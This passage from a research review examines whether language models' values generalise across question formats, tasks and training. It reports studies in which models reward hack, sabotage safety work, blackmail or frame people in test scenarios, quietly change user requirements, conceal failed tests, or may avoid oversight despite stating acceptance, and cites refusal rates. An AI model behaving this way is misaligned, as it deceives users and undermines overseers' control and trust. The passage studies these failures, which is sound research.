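The third and fourth rows show the differences between models' preferences. Of these differences, 87.6% depend on the format (.1963/(.1963 + .0279)), and only 12.4% would remain if the format changed. Imperfect measurement alone produces some apparent dependence, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which format had no effect. In those, the format-dependent share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

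The generalizability coefficient for a model's own pattern of preferences was .348 with all five formats, and .051 for one answer in one format. Asking each question ten times instead of five would raise the coefficient only from .348 to .378, while using ten formats instead of five would raise it to .516. Reaching .80 would take about 38 formats.

The 87.6% applies only to differences between models. An estimate of what one particular model prefers should also include the preferences it shares with other models. With those included, Hung's figures imply that about 30% of the repeatable variation in a model's preferences would remain after a change of format, because (.1883 + .0279) is 30% of the first four rows combined. That is still low, but more than twice the 12.4%.

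Averaged over the models, forced choice and self-prediction ranked the outcomes almost identically (a correlation of .99), and the two games also agreed closely (.86). But forced choice correlated at only .01 with the numerical game and −.29 with the verbal one. Two researchers who both used forced choice would therefore replicate each other's results and could easily conclude that they had measured something general.

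### The exception for human oversight

Hung also analysed each outcome separately:

| Outcome | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | .894 |
| Criticism | .769 |
| Properties of a successor model | .746 |
| Engaging work | .624 |
| Shutdown | .305 |
| Deletion of weights | .000 |
| Memory between conversations | .000 |

Human oversight is the only one of the 15 outcomes to reach .80. Some models were consistently more willing than others to accept oversight, relative to their preferences for the other outcomes, and this hardly depended on which of Hung's five question formats was used. This exception is encouraging for AI safety because developers particularly want to know whether a model accepts oversight. But it is the highest of 15 results from five models, so it needs replication. It also concerns stated choices, and a model that accepts oversight in all five formats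 might still avoid it while working.

The coefficient would be zero if all five models strongly disliked deletion to the same degree, so a zero doesn't mean that models have no preference. Hung similarly notes that these formats couldn't tell the models apart on four outcomes, which doesn't show that the models were indifferent.

### How far to trust the 87.6%

Hung carried out the study in a short research sprint, and it has several weaknesses. The analysis needed a score in every cell, so Hung dropped Claude, Llama and Hermes, a version of Llama with different post-training. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and gave an exchange rate of zero every time. Hermes often ran past the length limit. The result therefore covers only GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, and the three dropped models might have been more or less consistent than these.

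The analysis kept Gemini, although 96% of its exchange rates were also zero. Rescaling nearly constant scores to a standard spread magnifies the few answers that differ, which can make random variation look like an effect of format.

The verbal game may also have been scored in the wrong direction. Both negative correlations between formats involve this game, and Hung had to write part of its wording. If that wording reversed the scale, some of the disagreement between formats comes from the error. The error can't be the main explanation, however, because the format-dependent part stayed between 81.3% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one format. It stayed between 78.4% and 92.5% when Hung removed any one model, so neither the verbal game nor Gemini alone accounts for the result.

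The estimate of 38 formats is less secure. It assumes that new formats would be like a random sample of formats similar to these five, two of which are nearly duplicates. Carefully designed formats might agree more closely with each other, and a few could then be enough. None of the five measured what a model does in a task, so the study also can't show which format comes closest to behaviour.

The main finding seems likely to hold for these five models and outcomes. A preference measured in only one format is weak evidence of how a model differs from others.

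### Which percentages can be compared

These studies all report shares of variance, but the shares have different denominators:

| Study | Who or what differs | Reported share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yost and colleagues | 250 personas | 38.9% for the scenario | All variation in the chosen actions |
| Gringras | Six models | 15.1% for the benchmark, 0.5% for the scaffold | All variation in single safe-or-unsafe results |
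| Hung | Five models | 87.6% for the format | Repeatable differences between models' preferences |

As a share of all variation, the effect behind Hung's 87.6% is 18.6%, so the larger figure doesn't mean that format matters nearly six times as much as the choice of benchmark. Gringras's shares are small partly because single results vary so much. Some questions are harder than others, and 77.6% of the variance remains after the main effects and two-way interactions. Hung's 87.6% also isn't comparable to the 81% to 90% that Meyer and colleagues attributed to response bias, because they compared models' average answers on a trait and Hung compared patterns across outcomes.

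The shares for scenario and benchmark also reflect average behaviour rather than how individuals rank, and the 15.1% depends on how difficult the benchmarks are. If Gringras had replaced one benchmark with an easier one, the share would have changed even if every model's values had stayed the same.

A fairer comparison uses the common share, the part of the stable differences between individuals that is general. It is 12.4% in Hung's study and at least 6% in Yost and colleagues' study. Even these figures aren't fully comparable, because Yost and colleagues changed the scenario while Hung changed the question format. A low share suggests in the first case that personas behave differently in different situations, and in the second that the formats don't measure the same thing.

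### A narrow value or a poor instrument

As with traits and methods, researchers can separate these explanations by testing every combination of situation and format. The table gives hypothetical percentages of honest answers for three models. In one format, the model picks a reply from a list, and in the other, it writes its own.

| Model | Customers, picks | Customers, writes | Failed tests, picks | Failed tests, writes |
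|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 95 | 93 | 40 | 42 |
| F | 95 | 45 | 92 | 40 |
| G | 95 | 45 | 40 | 90 |

Model E's honesty is narrow, because in both formats it is less honest in code reports about failed tests than in replies to customers. Model F is about equally honest in the two situations, but its scores depend heavily on the format. Someone who tested customer replies with a list and code reports with free writing would get scores of 95 and 40, almost the same as for model E, and would wrongly conclude that model F's honesty is narrow. Model G's results depend on the combination of situation and format, so testing only one format doesn't reliably show where it is honest.

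A format effect isn't always a fault in the test. An agent that reports on its code has to write the report, so model F's 40% is the figure that matters to its users. The list is a poor test in this case because it measures whether the model recognizes an honest reply.

Gringras ran a small experiment of this kind, with five models and a simpler scaffold that kept each question whole. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. When they wrote their own answers, the figures were 837 with it and 843 without. The format therefore had a much larger effect than the scaffold. On the sycophancy questions, written answers were safe 19.6 percentage points more often. The ranking of the models also changed, with GPT-5.2 scoring highest on multiple choice and Opus 4.6 on written answers.

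Part of that gap may come from grading, since a program checked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the written ones. The format also helps explain why map-reduce looked harmful. That scaffold usually left the answer options out of the smaller questions, so the model answered open questions and then had to match the results to the options.

The instrument can also fail in simpler ways. When Gringras tried three existing agent frameworks on the bias questions, the testing program left the answer options out of the prompts. The models never saw "unknown" as an option, so none of them chose it, even though it is often the unbiased answer. As a result, the frameworks seemed to have made every model biased. Gringras found the error by reading the exact text that the models had received.

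## Behaviour recorded while agents work

Agents leave logs of their work. The log of a programming task, for example, contains the commands the agent ran, the output of each command and what the agent told its user at the end. Researchers who study these logs don't have to write questions, so they avoid the problem of choosing a question format.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* applies trait psychology to these logs. The researchers gathered 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks. They discarded incomplete and very short runs and kept only models with runs in at least two of twelve kinds of task, such as software engineering, office work and security. They then drew at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and scaffold, so that common combinations wouldn't dominate the sample. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 scaffolds.

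The researchers described each run with 318 features. The open model GPT-OSS-120B labelled what the agent did at every step, using ten categories such as planning, reasoning and executing. These labels gave 211 features, such as how often planning follows reflection. The other 107 came from a program that counts certain types of words and phrases, such as negations or polite phrases.

### Three tests for a trait

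The researchers first estimated how much each task and scaffold raises or lowers a feature in all models, and subtracted that amount. A feature then had to pass three tests:

- *Repeatability:* They split each model's runs on a task into random halves and correlated the averages of the two halves. After the Spearman–Brown correction, the result had to reach .70.
- *Consistency across tasks:* They correlated the models' averages on one task with their averages on another. The mean over all pairs of tasks had to reach .30.
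- *Discrimination:* Differences between models had to account for at least 10% of the remaining variance among single runs.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 passed all three. The frequency of "we" in a model's writing passed all three easily, with results of .99, .71 and 49%. The 61 features that failed the second test were repeatable within a task, but the differences between models mostly didn't carry over to other tasks.

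The researchers took the threshold of .30 from Mischel's ceiling because they wanted features to be at least as consistent as human traits. But Mischel's figure mostly describes single acts, while they correlated averages over many runs. If a single act has a reliability of .36, the day-to-day correlation in Epstein's first study, then a correlation of .30 between single acts in two situations implies a correlation of .30/.36, or .83, between people's typical behaviour in those situations. The averages for the 79 features typically have a reliability of about .94, so the same .30 implies only .32.

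A feature at the threshold therefore has a common share of about a third, and the other two thirds of the stable differences between models are task-specific. The median feature among the 79 has a cross-task correlation of .49, which implies a common share of about half. That is higher than the 12.4% in Hung's study of question formats, but the researchers selected these features for their consistency.

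The tasks may also be less varied than they appear. Just over half of the runs come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The researchers divided these tasks into science, security, software engineering and other categories, but an agent may work in much the same way on all of them.

Because the researchers subtracted the averages first, planning could count as perfectly consistent even if every model planned far less in office work than in programming. The third test also excludes anything that all models do equally, so the procedure would miss a broad value that they all hold. For example, if none of the 80 models ever deleted a user's files without permission, that restraint would fail the test, however many situations it covered.

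### Six styles of work

The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved influences behind many correlated features. They found two factors in what agents do and four in how they write:

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | High scorer | Low scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting again | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
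| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen 3.6 27B |
| Energetic | Narrates its checks, as in "Great, I can see" | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "never", "all" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |

These mostly describe style, though some of their names suggest conduct. An agent that politely conceals a failed test can score high on Responsible. Planful comes closer to conduct, but it measures whether a model states plans, and a model can state a plan without following it.

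The researchers repeated the whole analysis twelve times, leaving out one kind of task each time. Both action factors reappeared in all twelve runs. The Absolutist factor was the least stable, and no matching factor appeared when they left out dialogue tasks.

The labels behind the action factors are less reliable. When a person labelled 56 of the steps that GPT-OSS-120B had labelled, their chance-corrected agreement was only .30 overall, .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning. Stable differences between models don't show that the labels are correct, because a labelling model that makes the same mistakes every time would also produce them. Companies also differ in how much of a model's reasoning they release, which could affect how much planning appears in a log.

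The factors' mean absolute correlation of .11 with Big Five self-reports is about what chance would produce. The reported significance levels imply that about 65 models had both kinds of score, and with that many models, the mean absolute correlation between unrelated scores would be about .10. Even the Energetic factor and extraversion correlated at only .07. Since response bias dominates many models' questionnaire scores, these low correlations are better evidence against the questionnaires than against the factors.

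A model's style may change from one version to the next. Newer models tended to score much lower on Responsible (a correlation of −.68 with release date). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, and Claude Opus 4.7 had one of the lowest.

### Habits on everyday tasks

AgentHabit, the benchmark by Song and colleagues, includes some behaviours that are closer to values. Three of the researchers and three language models read 408 runs and proposed ways the agents differed. The researchers merged the proposals into 23 axes, each with a fixed set of labels. The axes cover how agents deal with the user, gather information, justify decisions, check their work and deliver results.

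One axis records how the agent responds when a request's requirements can't all be met. It may explain the conflict, quietly change the request, or pretend to have met every requirement. Another axis records whether the agent checks its first result, including cases where it says it checked but doesn't show the check.

Eighteen models each did 86 everyday tasks three times, in areas from travel planning to legal documents, while another model played the user. Most GPT and Claude models explained conflicts between requirements and offered an alternative. Qwen and Google models more often changed or violated the requirements without making this clear.

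The habits are distinctive enough to identify a model. In a separate test with eight models, a classifier trained on 16 tasks told two models apart on a seventeenth task, from a new domain, 92.2% of the time. Chance was 50%, and accuracy was 72.8% when the labels were ratings on Schwartz's ten values. Some of a model's habits must therefore carry over to new domains.

But a few strong habits may be enough to recognize a model even if the rest of its behaviour varies. Two runs of the same model on the same task got the same label on 63.9% of the axes, compared with 52.5% for runs of different models. Most single habits are therefore much less distinctive than the whole profile.

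Song and colleagues also built one profile of each model from a random half of the 86 tasks and another from the other half. A profile's closest match in the other half came from the same model 89.9% of the time. Random halves contain similar mixtures of domains, so this test resembles Epstein's comparison of odd and even days. A model that behaved differently in law and in cooking could still match itself. Comparing a profile from legal tasks with one from cooking tasks would be a harder test of breadth.

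The axes show little sign of a general honesty trait. Knowing how clearly an agent identified its sources reduced the uncertainty about how it handled missing information by only 1.4%. However, labels for single runs are noisy, and an agent may omit sources to keep an answer short.

The models' stated habits matched their actual habits 50.9% of the time on average, ranging from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Instructions changed some habits much more than others. When a prompt told Gemma 4 31B to use decorative symbols extensively, it did so in 98.4% of runs, up from 16.5%. A prompt to cite sources throughout raised that behaviour only from 4.1% to 6.6%.

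### Sameness within one system

Another approach measures how similar one agent's runs are to each other, without ranking the agent against others. Banerjee and Raichura (2026) did this in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, using 9,191 programming runs by six systems. They trained a classifier to predict success from twelve features, such as the number of steps and the share of errors. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction for each run, and compared these patterns between runs.

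For three Llama agents, the average similarity was between .07 and .09 across all runs, and between .31 and .35 for repeated attempts at the same task. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both figures were above .80. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that an agent can approach each task the same way every time without approaching all tasks the same way.

That is possible, but these numbers support it only weakly. In a direct comparison of the twelve features, all six systems fell between .28 and .54, and the commercial models no longer stood out. The Llama agents also shared a scaffold, so the scaffold's effect is hard to separate from that of the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at the same task were less alike (.56) than its runs as a whole (.77), perhaps because the tasks with repeated attempts were unusual.

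### Values in real conversations

A model may recognize a benchmark run as a test, a problem that ordinary conversations largely avoid. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 308,210 Claude.ai conversations in which the answer required judgment. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and name the values in Claude's answers. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence an answer.

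The list contained 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness, which each appeared in 14% to 23% of the conversations. Transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness also varied least between tasks. Many others were specific to a context, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of disputed events. Huang and colleagues suggest that the steady values may resemble Schwartz's transsituational ones.

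Even transparency was only relatively steady, with a standard deviation across tasks of 1.23 times its mean. The list also treats "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" as separate values, so a single broad respect for autonomy would appear as several narrow values. Historical accuracy is also unlikely to appear where nobody mentions history.

Some of the values Claude expresses may come from the user. Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases when it supported that value, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Strong resistance occurred in only 3.0% of conversations, but these are the most informative because Claude's answer went against what the user wanted. In them, Claude tended to state ethical principles such as harm prevention openly.

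Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, follows up by analysing 309,815 conversations divided equally among three models and 20 languages. The researchers sorted the values into 339 groups and statistically removed the effects of task, topic and the user's values. They then found four axes based on which values tend to appear together, including warmth versus rigor and deference versus caution. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes account for about 15% of the variation left after those adjustments.

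The models differed reliably but only slightly. On deference versus caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 averaged .14 and .09 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 averaged .24 towards caution. The variance of these three averages is about 3% of the variance between conversations, so knowing which model wrote an answer barely helps predict where that answer falls. The corresponding share for people's momentary behaviour is 18% to 33%, although three models from one company are bound to be more alike than a random group of people.

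Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. These averages don't show whether the models rank in the same order in every language, for instance whether Sonnet 4.6 is always the warmest. Anthropic could check this, because it has about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. The labels came from Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models compared, so they may also reflect how that model classifies warmth and caution.

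### One failing in nine kinds of advice

A breadth test measures one tendency across several situations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closest to this. The researchers sorted about 38,000 requests for personal advice into nine domains and used a classifier to judge whether Claude's answers were sycophantic. Overall, 9% of the conversations included sycophancy, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

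Claude gave sycophantic answers more often when users pushed back (18%, compared with 9% otherwise), and users pushed back more often about relationships (21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere). But if pushback has the same effect in every domain, the extra pushback would raise the rate of sycophancy about relationships by only about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9), so most of the gap must have another cause. Claude may be less willing to disagree about relationships, or users may more often give a one-sided account. In conversations about spirituality, the classifier may also have wrongly labelled respect for a user's faith as flattery.

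### What a record leaves open

Researchers can use records to measure how often situations arise in practice and to find behaviour that no tester thought to look for. Huang and colleagues found rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which suggested possible attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. But users may account for some differences in recorded behaviour, because people who ask about relationships differ from those who ask about contracts, and they write differently. Users also choose their model, so someone who wants encouragement may pick one known for warmth. Researchers can statistically control only for differences they have measured, whereas in an experiment they can give every model the same request.

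A record rarely shows why a model acted as it did, or whether what it said was true. Agent logs are a partial exception, because they often contain both the output of a test and the agent's report on it. The 318 features in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* don't compare the two, so they can't distinguish a false report from an accurate one.

Researchers could use the same logs to measure honesty more directly. They would select runs in programming, data analysis and office work in which a check failed, and calculate the share in which the model admits the failure in its final message. They would need a share rather than a count because weaker models fail more checks and so have more chances to misreport. The failures would also differ in how serious and how easy to notice they were, so researchers would need to confirm any difference between models by giving them identical failures.

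## Whether a trained value spreads beyond the cases it was trained on

Researchers can't tell from a log what taught a model to behave as it does. If a finished model is honest both with customers and in its code reports, its developer may have taught it one broad habit or two separate ones. In a training experiment, researchers choose what to teach, test the model before and after, and look for changes in situations the training didn't cover. They also need a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of different training, because any training can change behaviour, but they don't need the dozens of models that a correlation would require.

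### Harm that spread

In the best-known result of this kind, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a similar pattern with reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a flawed grader without doing the task properly. Their models also began trying to sabotage safety work at about the point in training when they learned to reward hack.

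Jagadeesh and colleagues produced the effect by taking a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and fine-tuning it on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores fell by .35 and .30 on two health tests and by .36, .46 and .27 on three tests of general conduct, so the decline was about as large outside medicine as within it.

The leading explanation is that such training changes the model's persona. A pretrained model can write as many kinds of character, and an answer that harms the user fits a malicious character better than a helpful one. Training on such answers may bring out the malicious character, making the model behave badly in other tasks too. Miles Wang and colleagues found internal features linked to toxic characters and tested this explanation by strengthening them, which made models misbehave in many kinds of task. Tom Dupré la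 Tour found that training on bad advice suppresses features linked to explaining and advising, and that reactivating them restored good behaviour.

A technique called inoculation prompting fits this explanation. Researchers tell the model to misbehave during training, and afterwards it misbehaves less without that instruction. Even a helpful character might give bad answers when instructed to, so the training probably does less to change the character.

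### Good conduct learned in one field

Jagadeesh and colleagues then asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They gave two models identical reinforcement learning for 95% of the training. For the other 5%, one model continued with standard tasks, while the other had conversations about health in which a grader rewarded beneficial behaviour. Here are four results from tests that had nothing to do with health, on scales where 1 is best:

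| Test | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | .136 | .400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | .595 | .663 |
| Questions about alignment | .940 | .983 |
| General misalignment | .840 | .877 |

The last difference could be due to chance. The health-trained model did better on 17 of the 19 such tests, significantly so on 14, and did significantly worse on one. But .400 is a poor score, so what a model learns can spread to many areas without making its behavior acceptable in all of them.

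The researchers also trained a model on conversations from all twelve of their domains and checked whether the conversations alone could explain its gains. The model's scores improved on seven of ten representative tests when the grader rewarded beneficial behaviour, but training on the same conversations produced no significant gain on any of the ten when the grader rewarded only helpfulness and following instructions.

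Refusals might explain part of the improvement. The model trained on all twelve domains refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the model with standard training. But when neither model refused, the twelve-domain model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Its average gain was 9.1 percentage points over 53 tests, but 3.6 points on the 16 that used data from real conversations. It may behave better when a situation looks like a test, or the real conversations may have left less room for improvement.

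None of this shows that any single value spread. The dataset covers many traits, so the health-trained model may cheat less on code because it learned caution, not because its honesty about medicine carried over to code. Rewarding only truthfulness would test whether honesty itself spreads.

The results also show that surveys of finished models can miss a general tendency that training can strengthen. Training in one field improved scores on most of the tests outside it. Yet across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests correlated at only .107 on average, which is as low as many of Hartshorne and May's correlations for children. The two findings are compatible because models with similar safety training may differ little in a tendency they all share.

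### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues compared lessons that resembled their tests with lessons that didn't. In the fictional test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 worked as an agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different examples:

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
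|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on test-like examples that all showed it behaving well had little effect. The examples worked much better when the answers also explained the ethical considerations.

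In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only said what it thought. Training on them still changed how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself, and used less than a twentieth as much text as the largest set of test-like cases. The effect also spread further. In a broad automated audit, the model trained on advice misbehaved least overall, while training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour.

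Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers prepared the answers. As a final step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The test-like answers went through a different process, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using unfamiliar situations. Researchers could isolate it by rewriting both sets in the same way and repeating the audit.

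Training on other material that looked nothing like the tests also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Adding tools to ordinary chat training made misbehaviour in the agent tests fall faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

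These results are good evidence that a lesson can spread from chat to work as an agent. However, the advice and the tests both involve someone who could reach a goal by breaking the rules. An agent that has to report two failed software tests faces no obvious dilemma, so the lesson may not carry over to that case. The blackmail tests also cover only some of the ways agents go wrong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

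Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, writes less hopefully in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a remark in a research plan, not an experimental result, but it comes from a team that investigates why Claude misbehaves. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues chose to write about techniques that had generalized surprisingly well.

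### The prompt used in training

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* offers one explanation of why some trained behaviours stay narrow. The researchers taught two small models four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping their reasoning short, flattering users about their solutions, and reward hacking. They taught each behaviour under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models, and tested every model under other prompts as well.

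Behaviour trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spreads widely to other prompts. After this training, Qwen3-4B hacked its reward in 69.0% of coding tasks under that prompt and 69.5% under others. But after training under a prompt labelled "Competitor", reward hacking was 34.6 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others.

The proposed explanation is that a model has a default persona, which it shows without special instructions and which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that brings out this persona therefore changes the model's behaviour across prompts, while training under a prompt for an unusual character mostly changes how the model plays that character.

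To test this, the researchers ran 10,000 web texts through each model under each prompt and averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes to predict the next token. The further a prompt's average was from the default before training, the more narrowly the model applied what it learned. The correlation was .72 for Qwen3-4B and .59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers also deliberately changed the distance. They first trained a model to answer under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt, then taught it reward hacking under the same prompt. The gap between that prompt and the others fell from 18.5 points to −0.1. The gap also shrank for eight other combinations of prompt and behaviour.

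Extra training evidently also affects later lessons in ways that distance doesn't explain. In a control experiment with two unrelated prompts, the playful prompt stayed almost as far from the default as before, but the gap for flattery fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points and the gap for reward hacking rose from 18.5 to 26.0.

A developer can also keep a trained behaviour narrow on purpose. The researchers repeated the training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" with a penalty for changing the model's default answers. Qwen3-4B then hacked its reward 74.2% of the time under the training prompt but only 10.7% under other prompts. Someone who tested only under the training prompt would see similar rates with and without the penalty, and would miss the difference in how far the behaviour spread.

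All these experiments changed the system prompt and kept the same kind of task. They show how behaviour carries over between personas, but not whether honesty with customers carries over to code reports under the same persona.

### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

Researchers can also look for a common cause in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A direction is a particular pattern of change in these numbers, and a direction that corresponds to a character trait is called a persona vector. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to study undesirable traits such as sycophancy and making things up. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model writes to see whether its behaviour changes.

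If one direction is active both when a model is honest with customers and when it is honest about its code, and adding that direction makes the model more honest in both cases, the two kinds of honesty probably have a common cause. This would be stronger evidence of a common cause than a correlation across different companies' models.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for such causes of the Big Five traits in a model with 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they used 500 pairs of reactions to everyday situations. Both reactions in a pair were to the same situation, but one showed a high level of the trait and the other a low level. The researchers searched for internal features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction, and chose one feature per trait. They then steered the model on the TRAIT scenarios, a separate set of situations.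 The table gives the percentage of its choices that suited a high level of the trait:

| Trait | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Extraversion | 39.7 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Neuroticism | 10.2 | 21.2 | 44.1 |
| Openness | 51.6 | 52.1 | 54.4 |

Every trait moved in the expected direction, though openness hardly moved. The features also affected other social tasks. For example, steering towards agreeableness improved anger management and lowered performance on several tasks about acting independently. But the percentages in the table are averages over all the scenarios, so they don't show how widely each effect spread.

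Steering may also work better in some formats than in others. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, and found directions in the model's activations that tracked the scores. When the model had to pick five of ten statements about itself, steering shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted. When it wrote freely, for example about talking to a dissatisfied customer, steering had little visible effect. Adding the description of an extraverted character to the prompt cancelled the effect of steering even on the choice task. Frising and Balcells read the free answers but did not score them, so they could have missed a subtle change.

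Other methods do change open-ended answers. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter model by adjusting individual neurons linked to a trait, and used GPT-4o to rate the resulting answers. The questions were meant to bring out personality, so steering may have been easier than it would be in ordinary writing.

Wei and colleagues also found that the neurons linked to a trait depend on the topic. Within one trait, the neurons for the most distant topics differed about as much as the neurons for different traits. This suggests that a trait has no single internal cause. But the researchers selected neurons separately for each topic with a fixed cut-off, which probably exaggerated the differences because a neuron just below the cut-off counted as irrelevant. Steering with neurons matched to the topic scored 9.59 out of 10 on average, compared with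 9.43 for an existing method that ignores the topic. The traits in this model therefore probably have a shared part as well as parts specific to each topic, although both scores are close to the maximum, which could hide a larger difference.

Even a direction that worked in every situation wouldn't prove that a model's own honesty is broad. Steering shows what happens when researchers change the activations, but the model may rarely activate the direction on its own when it reports on code. Researchers would have to check that the direction is active during those reports and that removing it makes them less honest. The direction might also represent the idea of honesty, which even a dishonest model needs to understand a story about a liar.

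The lack of a shared direction wouldn't prove that honesty is narrow either, because a model could be honest in every situation while using a different internal process in each.

### Would a broader value last longer?

Developers would also like to know whether a broad value is harder for later training to remove. Jagadeesh and colleagues have some evidence on this. They gave the harmful medical training described above to a model that had already learned beneficial behaviour in all twelve domains. These are the average falls in its scores, compared with those of the model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning:

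| Model | Health tests | Tests of general conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | .33 | .36 |
| After beneficial training | .26 | .10 |

The beneficial training gave only slight protection against the bad medical advice itself, but it made the damage outside medicine much smaller.

The comparison doesn't show that breadth was responsible, because only one of the two models had any reinforcement learning, and 95% of that training consisted of standard tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have the same effect.

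The researchers had a better control when they attacked the models with prompts instead of training. A prompt that called for bad medical guidance lowered the average score of a model with the same amount of standard training from .395 to .144, but lowered the score of the model with beneficial training only from .455 to .336. A prompt for careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the beneficial training didn't simply make the model ignore prompts. But neither experiment compared broad training with narrow training, so the protection could come from how strongly the model learned the values rather than how widely they apply.

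Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it supported the earlier training and didn't test whether the benefits would survive training that pushed against them.

A direct test would separate breadth from the amount of training and the value's initial strength. Researchers could train one copy of a model on 1,200 conversations about honesty in law, and another on 100 conversations in each of twelve fields, including law. They would check that both copies were equally honest in legal work when honesty had the same drawbacks, and adjust the training if they weren't. Then they would fine-tune both on the same dishonest legal answers and measure how quickly honesty declined, in law and elsewhere. If the broadly trained copy stayed honest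 in law for longer, neither the amount of training nor the initial strength of its honesty could easily explain the difference.

Breadth could make a value either harder or easier to weaken through harmful training. Practice in many fields might give a model more ways to recognize that honesty matters, so that harmful training in one field leaves most of them intact. But if a broad value depends on one shared internal cause, harmful training that targets that cause could weaken the value everywhere, while separate habits would survive outside the field targeted.

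## Whether the psychological tools fit language models

Psychologists seldom have to ask whose traits they are measuring. A person has one body and one memory, belongs to a population of billions, and meets a limited range of situations in a day. Language models differ in all these respects, so a tool that works for people may give misleading results for models.

### What counts as one individual

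Philosophers who ask whether language models could have minds must first decide what would have the mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, weigh several candidates:

- *The weights.* The same weights can produce very different behaviour in different conversations, so critics doubt that one set of beliefs and desires could explain it all.
- *The hardware.* A single conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can process many conversations at once.
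- *One conversation.* The model carries information forward as it writes. When Claude composed a rhyming couplet, for example, a feature for the final word "rabbit" was active before the second line began. But a user can sometimes make the model switch character halfway through a conversation.
- *The persona.* Some characters, such as the default assistant, recur with much the same traits in many conversations.

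Beckmann and Butlin consider the conversation and two versions of the persona the strongest candidates. Personas have some basis in the model's activations. Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play 275 characters, and found that four dimensions captured 70% of the differences between characters in one model, while the other two needed 8 and 19. Values may also depend on the persona. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model prefers a task. It is strongly active for creative writing under the default persona, and for writing a phishing email under an evil one.

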